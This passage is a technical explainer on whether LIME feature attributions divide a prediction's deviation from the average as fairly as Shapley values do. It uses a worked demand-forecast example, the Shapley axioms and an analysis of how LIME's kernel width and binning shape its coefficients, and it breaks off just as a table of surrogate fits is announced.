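# Do LIME explanations divide a prediction's deviation from the average fairly among features? A comparison with Shapley values

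## What is being divided, and what makes a division fair

A machine-learning model turns a set of inputs into an output, usually a number such as the price of an apartment or the probability that a borrower will default. Each input, such as age or temperature, is called a *feature*. Many models combine their features in ways that nobody can read off from a formula, so people who rely on a prediction or are affected by it ask how much each feature contributed. Feature attribution is the branch of explainable AI that assigns each feature a number for its contribution. Two of the best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the participants.

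Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment of 50 square metres on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats. The model's *average prediction*, or baseline, is €310,000, the mean of its output over all the apartments in the data. The amount to divide among the features is the *deviation*, the prediction minus the average prediction, which here is −€10,000. The baseline needs no explanation in terms of this particular apartment because it is an average over all the apartments.

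A feature's *contribution*, or attribution, is the number that a method assigns to it for one prediction. In the apartment example, the park contributes €30,000, the floor area €10,000, the second floor nothing and the cat ban −€50,000, for a total deviation of −€10,000. Because contributions can be positive or negative, a single one can be larger than the total deviation, as the cat ban's is here by a factor of five. Expressing them as percentages of the deviation would therefore make little sense.

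LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. This linear model, called a *surrogate*, stands in for the complex model near that case, and its coefficients are the explanation. The Shapley value of a feature is the change in the prediction from adding that feature, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. The Shapley values of all the features always sum to the prediction's deviation from the average.

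LIME and Shapley values are closely related. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count both among 26 methods that simulate removing features and record how the model's behaviour changes. One difference is how they summarise the results. LIME fits a linear model to them, while SHAP, the usual name for Shapley values in this field, averages them. Molnar writes that LIME "does not guarantee that the prediction is fairly distributed among the features", whereas Shapley values do distribute it fairly.

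"Fairly" here refers to how credit is divided among features, not to justice toward the people the model scores. Suppose an employer's model marks applicants down for being over fifty. A fair division of credit will give age a large negative contribution, which describes the model correctly but doesn't make it any less discriminatory. Researchers who use Shapley values to explain unjust treatment of groups need to divide a different quantity. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) describes earlier work that used Shapley values to attribute a model's true and false positive rates to its features, and extends the division to include the levels of a sensitive feature (the categories of sex, say) alongside the features.

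### A forecast to divide

A made-up forecast, small enough to work through by hand, shows where the difficulty lies. A model predicts daily demand. Its average prediction is 100 units, and its prediction for one particular day is 190, so the deviation is 90. The day is hot, it is a holiday, and a public event is taking place. Heat adds 20 units and the holiday adds 10. A further 60 arises only when heat, holiday and event coincide. The model also receives a fourth input, which it ignores. In symbols,

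$$\text{forecast} = 100 + 20h + 10d + 60\,h\,d\,e,$$

where $h$, $d$ and $e$ equal 1 if the day is hot, a holiday and an event day respectively, and 0 otherwise.

Switching features on or off one at a time gives contributions that don't add up to the 90 units being divided. Starting from an ordinary day and switching on only one feature, heat adds 20, the holiday adds 10 and the event adds nothing. The total is 30, which leaves 60 units unassigned. Starting from the actual day and switching off only one feature, the forecast falls by 80 without heat, 70 without the holiday and 60 without the event. The total is 210 instead of 90, because each drop includes the same 60 units.

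With a linear model neither problem comes up. There, as Molnar shows, a feature's contribution is its weight times the gap between its value in this case and its average value,

$$\phi_j = \beta_j x_j - \beta_j\,E[X_j],$$

and these products sum to the deviation whatever the weights are. Had the model contained only the terms $20h$ and $10d$, nobody would dispute that heat contributes 20 and the holiday 10 relative to an ordinary day. The trouble comes from the 60, a joint effect that no feature produces without the others. Methods of attribution differ mostly in what they do with such effects.

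To handle joint effects, a method needs the model's output for combinations of features, not just individual ones. A *coalition* is a subset of the features that keep their actual values while the others count as absent. The term comes from cooperative game theory, where a coalition is a group of players who work together; here, the players are features. A *value function*, written $v(S)$, gives the model's output for each coalition $S$.

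Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so somebody has to choose a value to fill in, and that choice defines what "absent" means. In the apartment example, another apartment, drawn at random from the data, supplies the missing values. If the coalition is the park and the floor area, and the drawn apartment is on the first floor and allows cats, the model predicts a price of €320,000 for a 50-square-metre, first-floor apartment near a park with cats allowed. Restoring the cat ban lowers the prediction to €310,000, so the ban contributes −€10,000 for this coalition and this drawn apartment. Its final contribution of −€50,000 is an average over many drawn apartments and every coalition that the ban could join.

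The cases that supply the missing values are the *background data*. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, use every case in the data set as a donor in turn and take the mean:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} f(x_S,\, x_{k,\,N\setminus S}),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the actual values of the features in $S$, $N$ is the set of all features, and $x_{k,\,N\setminus S}$ holds the values of the absent features in the $k$-th of $t$ cases. With no features present this is the average prediction, and with all of them present it is the prediction itself, so the gap between the two ends is the deviation. A simpler choice is to take the absent values from one fixed reference case. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, list this option too, along with a third that draws the absent values only from cases resembling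 the one at hand. The three can lead to different contributions for the same prediction, and the survey concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

The demand forecast uses the single reference case, so absent features take the values of an ordinary day whose forecast is 100. For simplicity, 100 is also the average prediction. In real data, the forecast for a typical-looking day may differ from the average forecast, and using a single reference day then changes the amount to divide. The value function for this example has these entries.

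| Features present | Forecast |
|---|---|
| none | 100 |
| heat | 120 |
| holiday | 110 |
| event | 100 |
| heat, holiday | 130 |
| heat, event | 120 |
| holiday, event | 110 |
| heat, holiday, event | 190 |

Four inputs make sixteen coalitions. The table lists only the eight without the fourth input, because adding that input to any of them doesn't change the forecast.

### Joining in random order

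Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains the Shapley value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The players join one by one in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each player gets the amount by which the total rises when they join, and their value is the average of that amount over all orders.

One of the paper's examples is a market for gloves. Two people hold a right glove each, a third holds a left glove, and a pair sells for one dollar. The holder of the left glove completes a pair unless she comes first in line, so she brings in the dollar in two thirds of the orders and her value is about 67 cents. Each holder of a right glove brings in the dollar only when she comes second, directly after the holder of the left glove. This happens in one order out of six, so her value is about 17 cents.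 Shapley points out that under pure competition the glove in oversupply would fetch nothing. The random-order rule favours the holder of the scarce glove but still gives the other two some credit, since either of them could have completed the pair.

In a model, a feature joins when its input switches from the absent value to the actual one. The fourth input's position in the order makes no difference, so only the six orders of the other three need to be considered. The numbers below show how much each feature raises the forecast when it joins.

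| Order of joining | Heat | Holiday | Event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat, holiday, event | 20 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| heat, event, holiday | 20 | 70 | 0 | 90 |
| holiday, heat, event | 20 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| holiday, event, heat | 80 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| event, heat, holiday | 20 | 70 | 0 | 90 |
| event, holiday, heat | 80 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| **Average** | **40** | **30** | **20** | **90** |

The Shapley values are 40 for heat, 30 for the holiday, 20 for the event and 0 for the fourth input. Whichever of the first three features is added last is credited with the 60, and each is last in two of the six orders.

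The standard formula does the same averaging, but groups the orders by which features have already joined:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $|S|$ is the number in coalition $S$. The term in square brackets is feature $i$'s *marginal contribution* to $S$, the change it makes by joining. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With four inputs, it is 1/4 if $S$ contains none or all three of the others, and 1/12 if it contains one or two. Heat adds 80 to the two coalitions that contain both the holiday and the event. The one that also includes the fourth input has weight 1/4 and the other has weight 1/12, for a total of one third. Heat adds 20 to the remaining six coalitions, which have a combined weight of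 two thirds. A third of 80 plus two thirds of 20 is 40, as before.

Heat's Shapley value of 40 is an average over many comparisons, none of which yields 40 on this particular day. On a cooler day, the forecast would drop by 80, not 40. The value is also not the effect of rebuilding the model without the temperature column, a misreading that Molnar explicitly warns against.

The averaging also takes a lot of computation, because every added feature doubles the number of coalitions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features, which means around a million coalitions. With more features, software either samples some of the orders and reports an estimate, or uses the structure of particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

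### Four properties of a fair division

Averaging over orders is a reasonable procedure, but so are others, and describing a procedure does not show that it is fair. The usual way to justify the Shapley value is to list the properties a fair division should have, then find which rules have them.

*Efficiency* means that the contributions sum exactly to the deviation. Writers on machine learning also call it local accuracy or completeness. If the contributions to a deviation of 90 total only 30, most of the deviation is unexplained, and if they total 210, something has been counted more than once. The Shapley value is efficient because, in every order of joining, the steps lead from 100 to 190 and so total 90, and the average of rows that each total 90 also totals 90.

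Efficiency, the requirement that the contributions add up to the 90, is weak on its own. Giving each of the four inputs an equal 22.5 satisfies it, and so does giving 1,000 to the event and −910 to heat, but the reader learns nothing about the model from either division. Molnar cites efficiency when he credits Shapley values, but not LIME, with a fair distribution. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he treats all four properties together as the definition of a fair payout, which is the better standard.

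*Symmetry* requires two features to receive equal contributions if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. If two features affect the model's output in the same way, a difference between their contributions can only come from something irrelevant, such as the order of the columns in a spreadsheet. The breakDown method can produce such a difference. As Molnar describes it, breakDown starts with no features, adds the one that would contribute most, and repeats until all are in. For the forecast, it adds heat, then the holiday, then the event, and assigns them contributions of 20, 10 and 60. The event receives the whole joint effect because it was added last, although the other two features were just as necessary to that effect.

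The *null-feature property* gives zero to a feature that never changes the output, whichever coalition it joins. Game theorists call this a dummy or null player. An explanation that credits the fourth input with part of the forecast is wrong about the model and could send an analyst looking for an effect that does not exist. (The rule is open to dispute when dividing among people, since it leaves nothing for those who cannot produce, but features have no needs.) The equal split violates this property, and Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null player neutrality in TU-games*, show how much depends on it. Equal division has all the other properties in the list, and so does any mixture of equal division with the Shapley value. A half-and-half mixture would give heat 31.25, the holiday 26.25, the event 21.25 and the idle fourth input 11.25.

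*Additivity* means that if a prediction is the sum of two models' outputs, a feature's contribution to the prediction should equal the sum of its contributions to the two outputs. This is less intuitive than the other three, but it is useful in practice. A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of many decision trees, and additivity lets an analyst compute contributions tree by tree and average those. Additivity also keeps the division from depending on how the model is stored. Engineers could store the demand forecast as one program, or as a weather model and a calendar model whose outputs they add together. The forecast is the same either way, so a division that differed between the two would be hard to defend.

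### Why only one rule has all four

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule has these properties for every possible value function. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) presents the four properties as minimal requirements of fairness and consistency. Shapley's own list, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, had three properties, which were symmetry, linearity, and a requirement that the players who affect the proceeds share all of them. This last requirement combines efficiency and the null-feature property.

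The proof can be worked through on the forecast without using random orders, and the properties leave no choice at any step. The model splits into three parts: 20 units that depend on heat alone, 10 that depend on the holiday alone, and 60 that require heat, holiday and event together. In the heat part, the other inputs have no effect, so they get zero by the null-feature property, and heat gets all 20 by efficiency. The holiday gets its 10 in the same way. In the joint part, the fourth input has no effect and gets zero. The other three are interchangeable, since each adds 60 if the other two are present and nothing otherwise. Their contributions are therefore equal by symmetry and sum to 60 by efficiency, so each gets 20. By additivity, the totals are 20 + 20 = 40 for heat, 10 + 20 = 30 for the holiday, 20 for the event, and 0 for the fourth input.

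The argument generalises because every value function breaks down, in just one way, into joint effects of this kind, one for each group of features. Game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends. Some may be negative, as when two features partly duplicate each other and add less together than they would apart. Writing $c_R$ for the joint effect of the group $R$, the Shapley value becomes

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{c_R}{|R|},$$

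where the sum runs over all groups that include feature $i$. In words: each joint effect goes in equal parts to the features that produce it. For hand calculation this is often the quickest route, and it also makes plain what the Shapley value assumes about joint effects, namely that every feature necessary to one has an equal claim to it.

Relaxing any one of the four properties allows other rules, several of which the table applies to the forecast. Equal surplus and proportional allocation are older rules from game theory that Hiraki and colleagues examine as substitutes for the Shapley value that take less computation. Equal surplus gives each feature what it adds alone and splits the remainder equally among all the inputs. Proportional allocation divides the whole 90 in proportion to what each feature adds alone. Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value averages a feature's marginal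 contributions, but it gives every coalition the same weight.

| Rule | Heat | Holiday | Event | Fourth input | Total | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 90 | none |
| Equal split | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 90 | null feature |
| Equal surplus | 35 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 90 | null feature |
| One fixed order (heat, holiday, event) | 20 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 90 | symmetry |
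| Proportional allocation | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 90 | additivity |
| Banzhaf value | 35 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 75 | efficiency |

Five of the six rules give shares that sum to exactly 90, but their shares for the event differ by as much as 60 units. Proportional allocation is the most instructive alternative because its shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares and the idle input gets nothing, yet the event also gets zero even though the forecast would be 60 lower without it. The rule also fails additivity. Suppose the model is split into two parts, one containing the heat effect of 20 and the other containing the holiday's 10 and the joint 60. The rule gives heat 20 and the holiday 70 when applied to each part separately, but 60 and 30 when applied to the whole model.

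Shapley's theorem determines the division only after someone chooses the value function. Two analysts who fill in absent features differently are using different value functions, so they can get different Shapley values for the same prediction, even though both sets of values satisfy all four properties.

Additivity is the property that people find hardest to accept as a matter of fairness, but the Shapley value can be derived without assuming it. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, Young (1982) kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the null-feature property and additivity with a single condition, strong monotonicity. This condition requires that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the feature's own contribution does not fall. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets this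 condition, so the two replaced properties follow.

Young's proof relies on a consequence of the condition, that a feature's contribution can depend only on its own marginal contributions. Suppose the engineers revise the forecasting model so that a holiday adds 20 by itself instead of 10. The deviation grows to 100, so an equal split would raise heat's contribution from 22.5 to 25, although heat's effect in the model hasn't changed. Under the Shapley value, the holiday's contribution rises from 30 to 40 and the others stay the same.

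## Producing a LIME explanation and reading its numbers

The Shapley value comes from a list of properties that a division should have, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) developed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people decide whether to rely on a prediction or a model. They asked that an explanation be easy to read and match the model's behaviour near the case being explained, not that it divide up a total.

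"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction puts weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so the classifier has learned a quirk of the data set. A reader can notice this just by knowing which words matter most. Treating the numbers as shares of a prediction requires more than a correct ranking, and whether they meet that requirement depends on how LIME computes them.

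### From altered copies to coefficients

LIME works with a simplified description of each copy. A feature becomes 1 if the copy keeps what the case had and 0 otherwise, so the case itself is a row of ones. The procedure has six steps.

1. LIME makes altered copies of the case by changing features at random.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight between 0 and 1, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the case.
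4. It selects the features to include in the explanation, up to a number that the user sets.
5. It fits a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, with a penalty on large coefficients.
6. It reports the coefficients in order of size, ignoring their signs.

In its general form, the method looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises $L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$. The first term measures how badly $g$ imitates the complex model $f$ near the case $x$, and the second measures how complicated $g$ is. With a linear surrogate and the penalty that the software uses, this becomes

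$$\min_{\beta_0,\ldots,\beta_d}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Bigl(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2,\qquad \pi_i=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\nu^2}\Bigr).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ copies, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if that copy keeps feature $j$, and $D_i$ is its distance from the case. The constant $\beta_0$ is the *intercept*, which LIME does not assign to any feature. The rule for the weights $\pi_i$ is the *kernel*, and $\nu$ is the *kernel width*. At a distance of one width, a copy's weight falls to about 0.61. The formula in the 2016 paper has no 2 in the exponent. The source code of the tabular version, *lime tabular*, takes the square root of that formula, so the same width gives larger weights in the software than in the paper.

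The user can choose how to alter the case, how many copies to make, how to measure distance, the kernel width, the number of features to keep and the strength of the penalty $\lambda$. The paper's accompanying Python package, lime, has defaults for these settings. For tabular data, the defaults are 5,000 copies, at most ten features, and ridge regression, which is least squares with the squared penalty above.

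The paper and the package also select features differently. Ribeiro and colleagues pick features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets some coefficients to zero, and then refit without a penalty. By default, the package adds features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer. Otherwise, it fits all of them and keeps those with the largest weights. A feature that is not selected gets no coefficient, and its average effect becomes part of the intercept.

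An advantage of LIME is that the number of model runs does not double with each added feature, as it does for exact Shapley values. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

### The demand forecast again

The forecast from the previous section has four yes-or-no inputs, so LIME's explanation is easy to work out by hand. The package draws each input's value independently, according to how often that value occurs in the training data. Suppose each input takes its actual value on half of the training days. A copy then keeps each input with probability one half, and $D^2$ is the number of inputs that differ from the case. The default width is $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ columns, which is 1.5 here, so each changed input multiplies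 a copy's weight by about 0.80.

Because the copies' inputs are independent, each coefficient equals the weighted average forecast over copies that keep the feature minus the weighted average forecast over copies that change it. For heat this is $20+60q^2$, where $q$ is the weighted share of copies that keep any given input. The second term contains $q^2$ because heat adds the joint 60 only in copies that also keep both the holiday and the event. At the default width, $q$ is 0.555 and heat's coefficient is 38.5. The table leaves out the penalty and sampling noise, which are both small at these widths.

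| Kernel width | Heat | Holiday | Event | Fourth input | Intercept | Surrogate's forecast | Fit score ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.5 | 56.5 | 46.5 | 0 | 18.0 | 187.6 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 (default) | 38.5 | 28.5 | 18.5 | 0 | 79.4 | 165.0 | 0.72 |
| Very large | 35 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 85 | 160 | 0.70 |

With a very large width, all copies count equally and the coefficients are the Banzhaf values from the earlier comparison of rules. As the width shrinks, heat's coefficient rises towards 80, the drop in the forecast when only heat is removed.

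The training data matter as much as the width. Real holidays and public events occur on fewer than half of days. If each occurs on one training day in ten, LIME with the default width assigns about 21 to heat, 14 to the holiday and 4 to the event, because few copies contain the other conditions needed for the joint effect. The model and the day have not changed, and the forecast would still be 60 units lower without the event.

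### The numbers that the chart leaves out

The intercept is the surrogate's prediction for a copy that keeps nothing of the case. In the default row it is 79.4, although the model itself forecasts 100 for such a day. Nor is it the average prediction, except by coincidence. Adding all the coefficients to the intercept gives the surrogate's own prediction for the case, which is 165 here against the model's 190. (The next section takes up what this gap means for the sum of the contributions.)

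The fit score, $R^2$, is the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, where 1 is a perfect fit. It measures the fit across all the copies, not just at the case being explained. A low score is good reason to distrust the coefficients, because it means the model is far from linear over the region the kernel covers. A high score is weaker evidence in their favour, since the narrowest kernel in the table has the best score but the coefficients furthest from the Shapley values of 40, 30 and 20.

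LIME's usual bar chart shows only features and their coefficients, as does the list that `as_list` returns. The explanation object holds the other numbers under `intercept`, `local_pred` and `score`, so someone who receives only the chart cannot check them. Setting `verbose=True` prints the intercept and the surrogate's prediction next to the model's own output.

### Four versions with different units

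A LIME coefficient of 5 can mean several things, depending on the type of data and one setting.

| Version | How a copy differs from the case | What a coefficient measures | Default width | Default copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, with bins (default) | values from randomly chosen bins | being in the case's bin instead of another | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | 5,000 |
| Tabular, binning off | values from a normal distribution | a rise of one standard deviation | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | 5,000 |
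| Text | missing words | keeping a word | 25 | 5,000 |
| Image | covered regions | keeping a region | 0.25 | 1,000 |

By default, tabular LIME divides each continuous feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To alter a temperature, it picks a bin at random and then a value inside that bin. The chart labels the feature with its bin, such as "18 < temperature ≤ 24", and the coefficient compares days in that bin with days in the other three. If the top bin starts at 24 degrees, LIME treats a day at 25 and a day at 35 as equally hot. If the two days' other features also share bins, their explanations are the same apart from sampling noise.

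With binning off, the package standardises continuous features, so a coefficient is a slope, the change in the surrogate's output when the feature rises by one standard deviation. The feature's contribution is this slope times its standardised value. If demand falls by 5 units per standard deviation of temperature and the day is two standard deviations colder than average, the cold adds 10 units, but the chart shows −5. For this reason iml, an R package with its own version of LIME, plots the effect (slope times value). Standardising also makes the average the point of comparison. SelfExplainML's *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)*, the manual page of another implementation, gives an example in which the hour of the day contributes a lot to a prediction for 11 am. After the user centres the data, the contribution nearly vanishes, even though the fitted model is the same,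 because 11 am is close to the average hour and the intercept absorbs the effect.

When text LIME deletes a word, it removes every occurrence at once. For a classifier, a coefficient of 0.14 means that, in the surrogate model, keeping the word raises the predicted probability by about 14 percentage points. Image LIME first divides the picture into *super-pixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and covers some of them with a plain colour. Using patches limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia photographs as retro, the presence or absence of patches cannot explain the prediction, because no patch is responsible.

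The widths in the table are not comparable across rows because the distances differ. Tabular LIME uses ordinary Euclidean distance. Text and image LIME use cosine distance, which depends on the share of words or patches that remain, and the text version multiplies it by 100. The R port of lime uses Gower distance, which combines numerical and categorical differences on a common scale. DEEL-AI's implementation makes 150 copies and sets the width to 45, though DEEL-AI warns users to adapt the width to the size of their inputs. A report of LIME coefficients therefore needs to name the software as well as the settings, because "LIME with default settings" can mean several different methods.

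### What the coefficients converge to

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same case give slightly different coefficients. As the number of copies grows, the coefficients converge to values that several papers have derived.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the earliest of these analyses, covers linear models and a slightly simplified tabular LIME that measures distance between actual values instead of between bins. Each coefficient converges to the model's partial derivative for that feature (its slope) times a constant. A feature that the model ignores gets zero, up to noise. However, the constants differ between features. For the model $10x_1-10x_2$, with eight further unused inputs and a width of 1, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equal in size. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the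 magnitudes, which counts against using them as shares.

The default version came next. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived a formula that holds for any bounded model, as long as LIME keeps all features and the penalty is negligible. With 5,000 copies and a wide kernel, the default penalty of 1 makes no visible difference. Their formula simplifies to

$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[f \mid z_j=1\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[f \mid z_j=0\bigr],$$

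where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over copies, weighted by the kernel. This is the same difference of averages that gave the coefficients for the demand forecast, with bins in place of yes-or-no inputs.

If the model is linear, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the feature's weight times the gap between the mean of the case's bin and the mean of the other bins, whatever the kernel width. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and has weight 2, and its value in this case is 1. With four bins, the case falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose mean is 2.5, while the other three bin means average −0.83. The gap is 3.33, so LIME's coefficient is 2 × 3.33, or about 6.7. The feature's average is 0, so its Shapley value is 2 × 1, or 2. If the feature's value rises from 1 to 4, its Shapley value rises to 8, but LIME's coefficient doesn't change because both values fall in the same bin.

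For text, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) found a longer formula in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, because LIME deletes a random number of words, which makes the presence of one word informative about the others. The formula gives reassuring results in simple cases. If the model is linear in TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere, a word's coefficient is roughly its weight in the model times its score. For small decision trees, the words that determine the prediction get the large coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui also analyzed the image version of LIME that year.

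### Why coefficients vanish or change sign

In the example with $10x_1-10x_2$, reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 removes the second feature from the explanation, although the model depends on both features equally strongly. This happens because the features are binned while the kernel uses actual distances.

Suppose a model's forecast rises steadily with temperature, measured in standard deviations from its mean. The day being explained is at 0.5, in a bin that runs from 0 to 0.67. A narrow kernel gives weight only to copies near 0.5, and those outside the bin are mostly just above 0.67. They are warmer than the copies inside it, so being in the bin appears to lower the forecast and the coefficient is negative. A wide kernel also gives weight to the many colder copies, which makes the coefficient positive. At an intermediate width, about 0.69 if the data follow a normal distribution,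 the copies inside and outside the bin have the same weighted average temperature and the coefficient is zero.

The default version avoids this problem because its kernel only counts how many bins differ, but the number of bins can cause a similar one. In the evenly spread example, using five bins instead of four puts a case at 1 in the middle bin, whose mean of 0 equals the mean of the other bins. The coefficient is then zero whatever the feature's weight in the model. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this effect in an experiment with ten features, where switching from four bins to five wiped out the whole explanation.

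For nonlinear models, the width can change a coefficient's sign in the default version as well. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this for a model trained on wine data. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same in text, where the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, on a scale where the default is 0.25. The documentation of eli5, another package that includes LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

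Some of these reversals are legitimate. Suppose that in the demand forecast the combination of heat, holiday and event cut demand by 60 units instead of adding 60. Heat's coefficient would be $20-60q^2$, which is 5 for a very wide kernel and −26.5 at a width of 0.5. Both values are correct, because heat raises demand on most days but lowers it on a holiday with an event, and the kernel width determines how much weight each kind of day gets. The zero in the five-bin example can't be justified this way, because the model there depends on the feature in the same way everywhere.

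Very small widths cause a separate problem. Garreau and von Luxburg state that all coefficients go to zero as the width does, and their experiments with the default settings agree. This happens because of the penalty. In the demand forecast, a width of 0.1 multiplies a copy's weight by $e^{-50}$ for every changed input, so the altered copies count for practically nothing and the penalty pushes the fit to a constant. Without the penalty, the coefficients would approach the effect of changing one feature alone, such as 80 for heat. Their result for linear models doesn't depend on the width, which also rules out a limit of zero in the unpenalised case. In practice, as the kernel narrows, explanations become noisy well before the coefficients get close to zero, because few copies carry any weight.

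At the other extreme, widening the kernel eventually has no further effect because all weights approach 1. A coefficient then becomes the average output with the feature in its bin minus the average output with it elsewhere. The explanation is stable, but no longer local in any useful sense.

### Choosing a width

Researchers disagree about whether the default width is a good compromise. Garreau and von Luxburg consider it satisfactory for tabular data and recommend large widths, which avoid the region where coefficients vanish or change sign. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which proposes a variant called HF-LIME, argues that the default is too wide to count as truly local. The weights in the binned version support this argument, since a copy that differs from the case in every feature still has a weight of 0.41, however many features there are. Text LIME is more selective at its default,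 with a weight of about 0.5 for a document that has lost half its words and 0.02 for one that has lost nine tenths.

The best-known attempt to automate the choice of kernel width is OptiLIME, which Visani, Bagli and Chesani proposed in 2020. According to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, it searches for the width that best balances stability (agreement between repeated runs) against fidelity (closeness of fit). A straight line usually fits well in the small region a narrow kernel covers, but the fit relies on fewer copies, so the coefficients vary more from run to run. The survey also describes a method that adapts the kernel while fitting the surrogate. Sarpong and Commey describe MAPLE, which uses an ensemble of decision trees instead of a distance-based kernel to decide which training cases count as neighbours.

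*Green LIME* (2025) says the choice of width is still under discussion. It describes the choice as hard because the width should be small where the model is strongly non-linear, and users who need an explanation rarely know where that is. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists the width among LIME's sensitive settings, together with the distance measure and the way of altering the case. Published comparisons set the width by hand. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, uses a width of 0.1 and only 200 copies per case. This width is less extreme than it would be with bins, because the copies come from continuous random changes and can lie very close to the case.

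Better surrogates reduce the error but don't remove the choice of width. Averaged over data sets, models and widths, HF-LIME's imitation error was 64.8% lower than ordinary LIME's, and that of LEMON, an earlier variant, was 47% lower. These figures measure how closely a surrogate tracks the model around the case. Dividing a deviation from the average involves a longer distance, from a typical case to this one, and a surrogate that is excellent within a small neighbourhood may provide little information about the model over most of that distance.

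## Testing whether the contributions add up

Testing a method for efficiency means adding up all the contributions it gives for one case and comparing the total with the deviation. For the demand forecast, the total should be 90. The *shortfall* is the deviation minus the total, so it is negative if the total is larger than the deviation.

The test has to compare the sum of the contributions with the prediction's deviation from the average, not with the prediction itself. *Why model why?* (2020), an assessment of LIME, objects that LIME's scores do not add up to the predicted probability. In its example, afternoon humidity alone scores 0.31, although the predicted probability of rain is 0.21. This isn't an error in itself, because Shapley values do not sum to the prediction either, and a single contribution can exceed the total, as the cat ban's did. But the paper is right that users who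 see only the scores cannot work out how they relate to the prediction.

Small differences may be due to rounding. In *Shapley Values*, a model gives a penguin a 0.21 probability of being female, against an average of 0.51. Molnar reports the deviation as −0.31, although subtracting these figures gives −0.30.

### Where a shortfall comes from

The surrogate's prediction for the case, $g(x)$, is the intercept plus all the coefficients, so the coefficients sum to $g(x)-\beta_0$. Subtracting this from the deviation, with $\bar f$ for the average prediction, gives

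$$\underbrace{f(x)-\bar f-\sum_j\beta_j}_{\text{shortfall}}=\underbrace{f(x)-g(x)}_{\text{prediction gap}}+\underbrace{\beta_0-\bar f}_{\text{intercept gap}}.$$

The *prediction gap* is the amount by which the surrogate underestimates the model's output for the case. The *intercept gap* is the amount by which the surrogate's intercept exceeds the average prediction. The equation is arithmetic, so it holds for every kernel, penalty and number of copies. LIME does not report the average prediction, so the user must calculate it by running the model on the reference cases. For a classifier, all the numbers must refer to the same class and use the same scale, such as probabilities.

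A surrogate can predict the case perfectly and still fail the test. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines local accuracy by the equation $f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$ for a case with all its features present. This equation requires the surrogate to match the model's prediction but does not fix the constant $\phi_0$. Local accuracy is equivalent to efficiency only if $\phi_0$ is also the model's output with no features present, a condition the paper adds later in its theorem on regression weights.

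### The forecast under different weights

Each surrogate in the table is an unpenalized least-squares fit to the sixteen coalitions of the demand forecast. The first four rows differ only in how they weight the coalitions. The last row uses equal weights but keeps only the two features with the largest coefficients.

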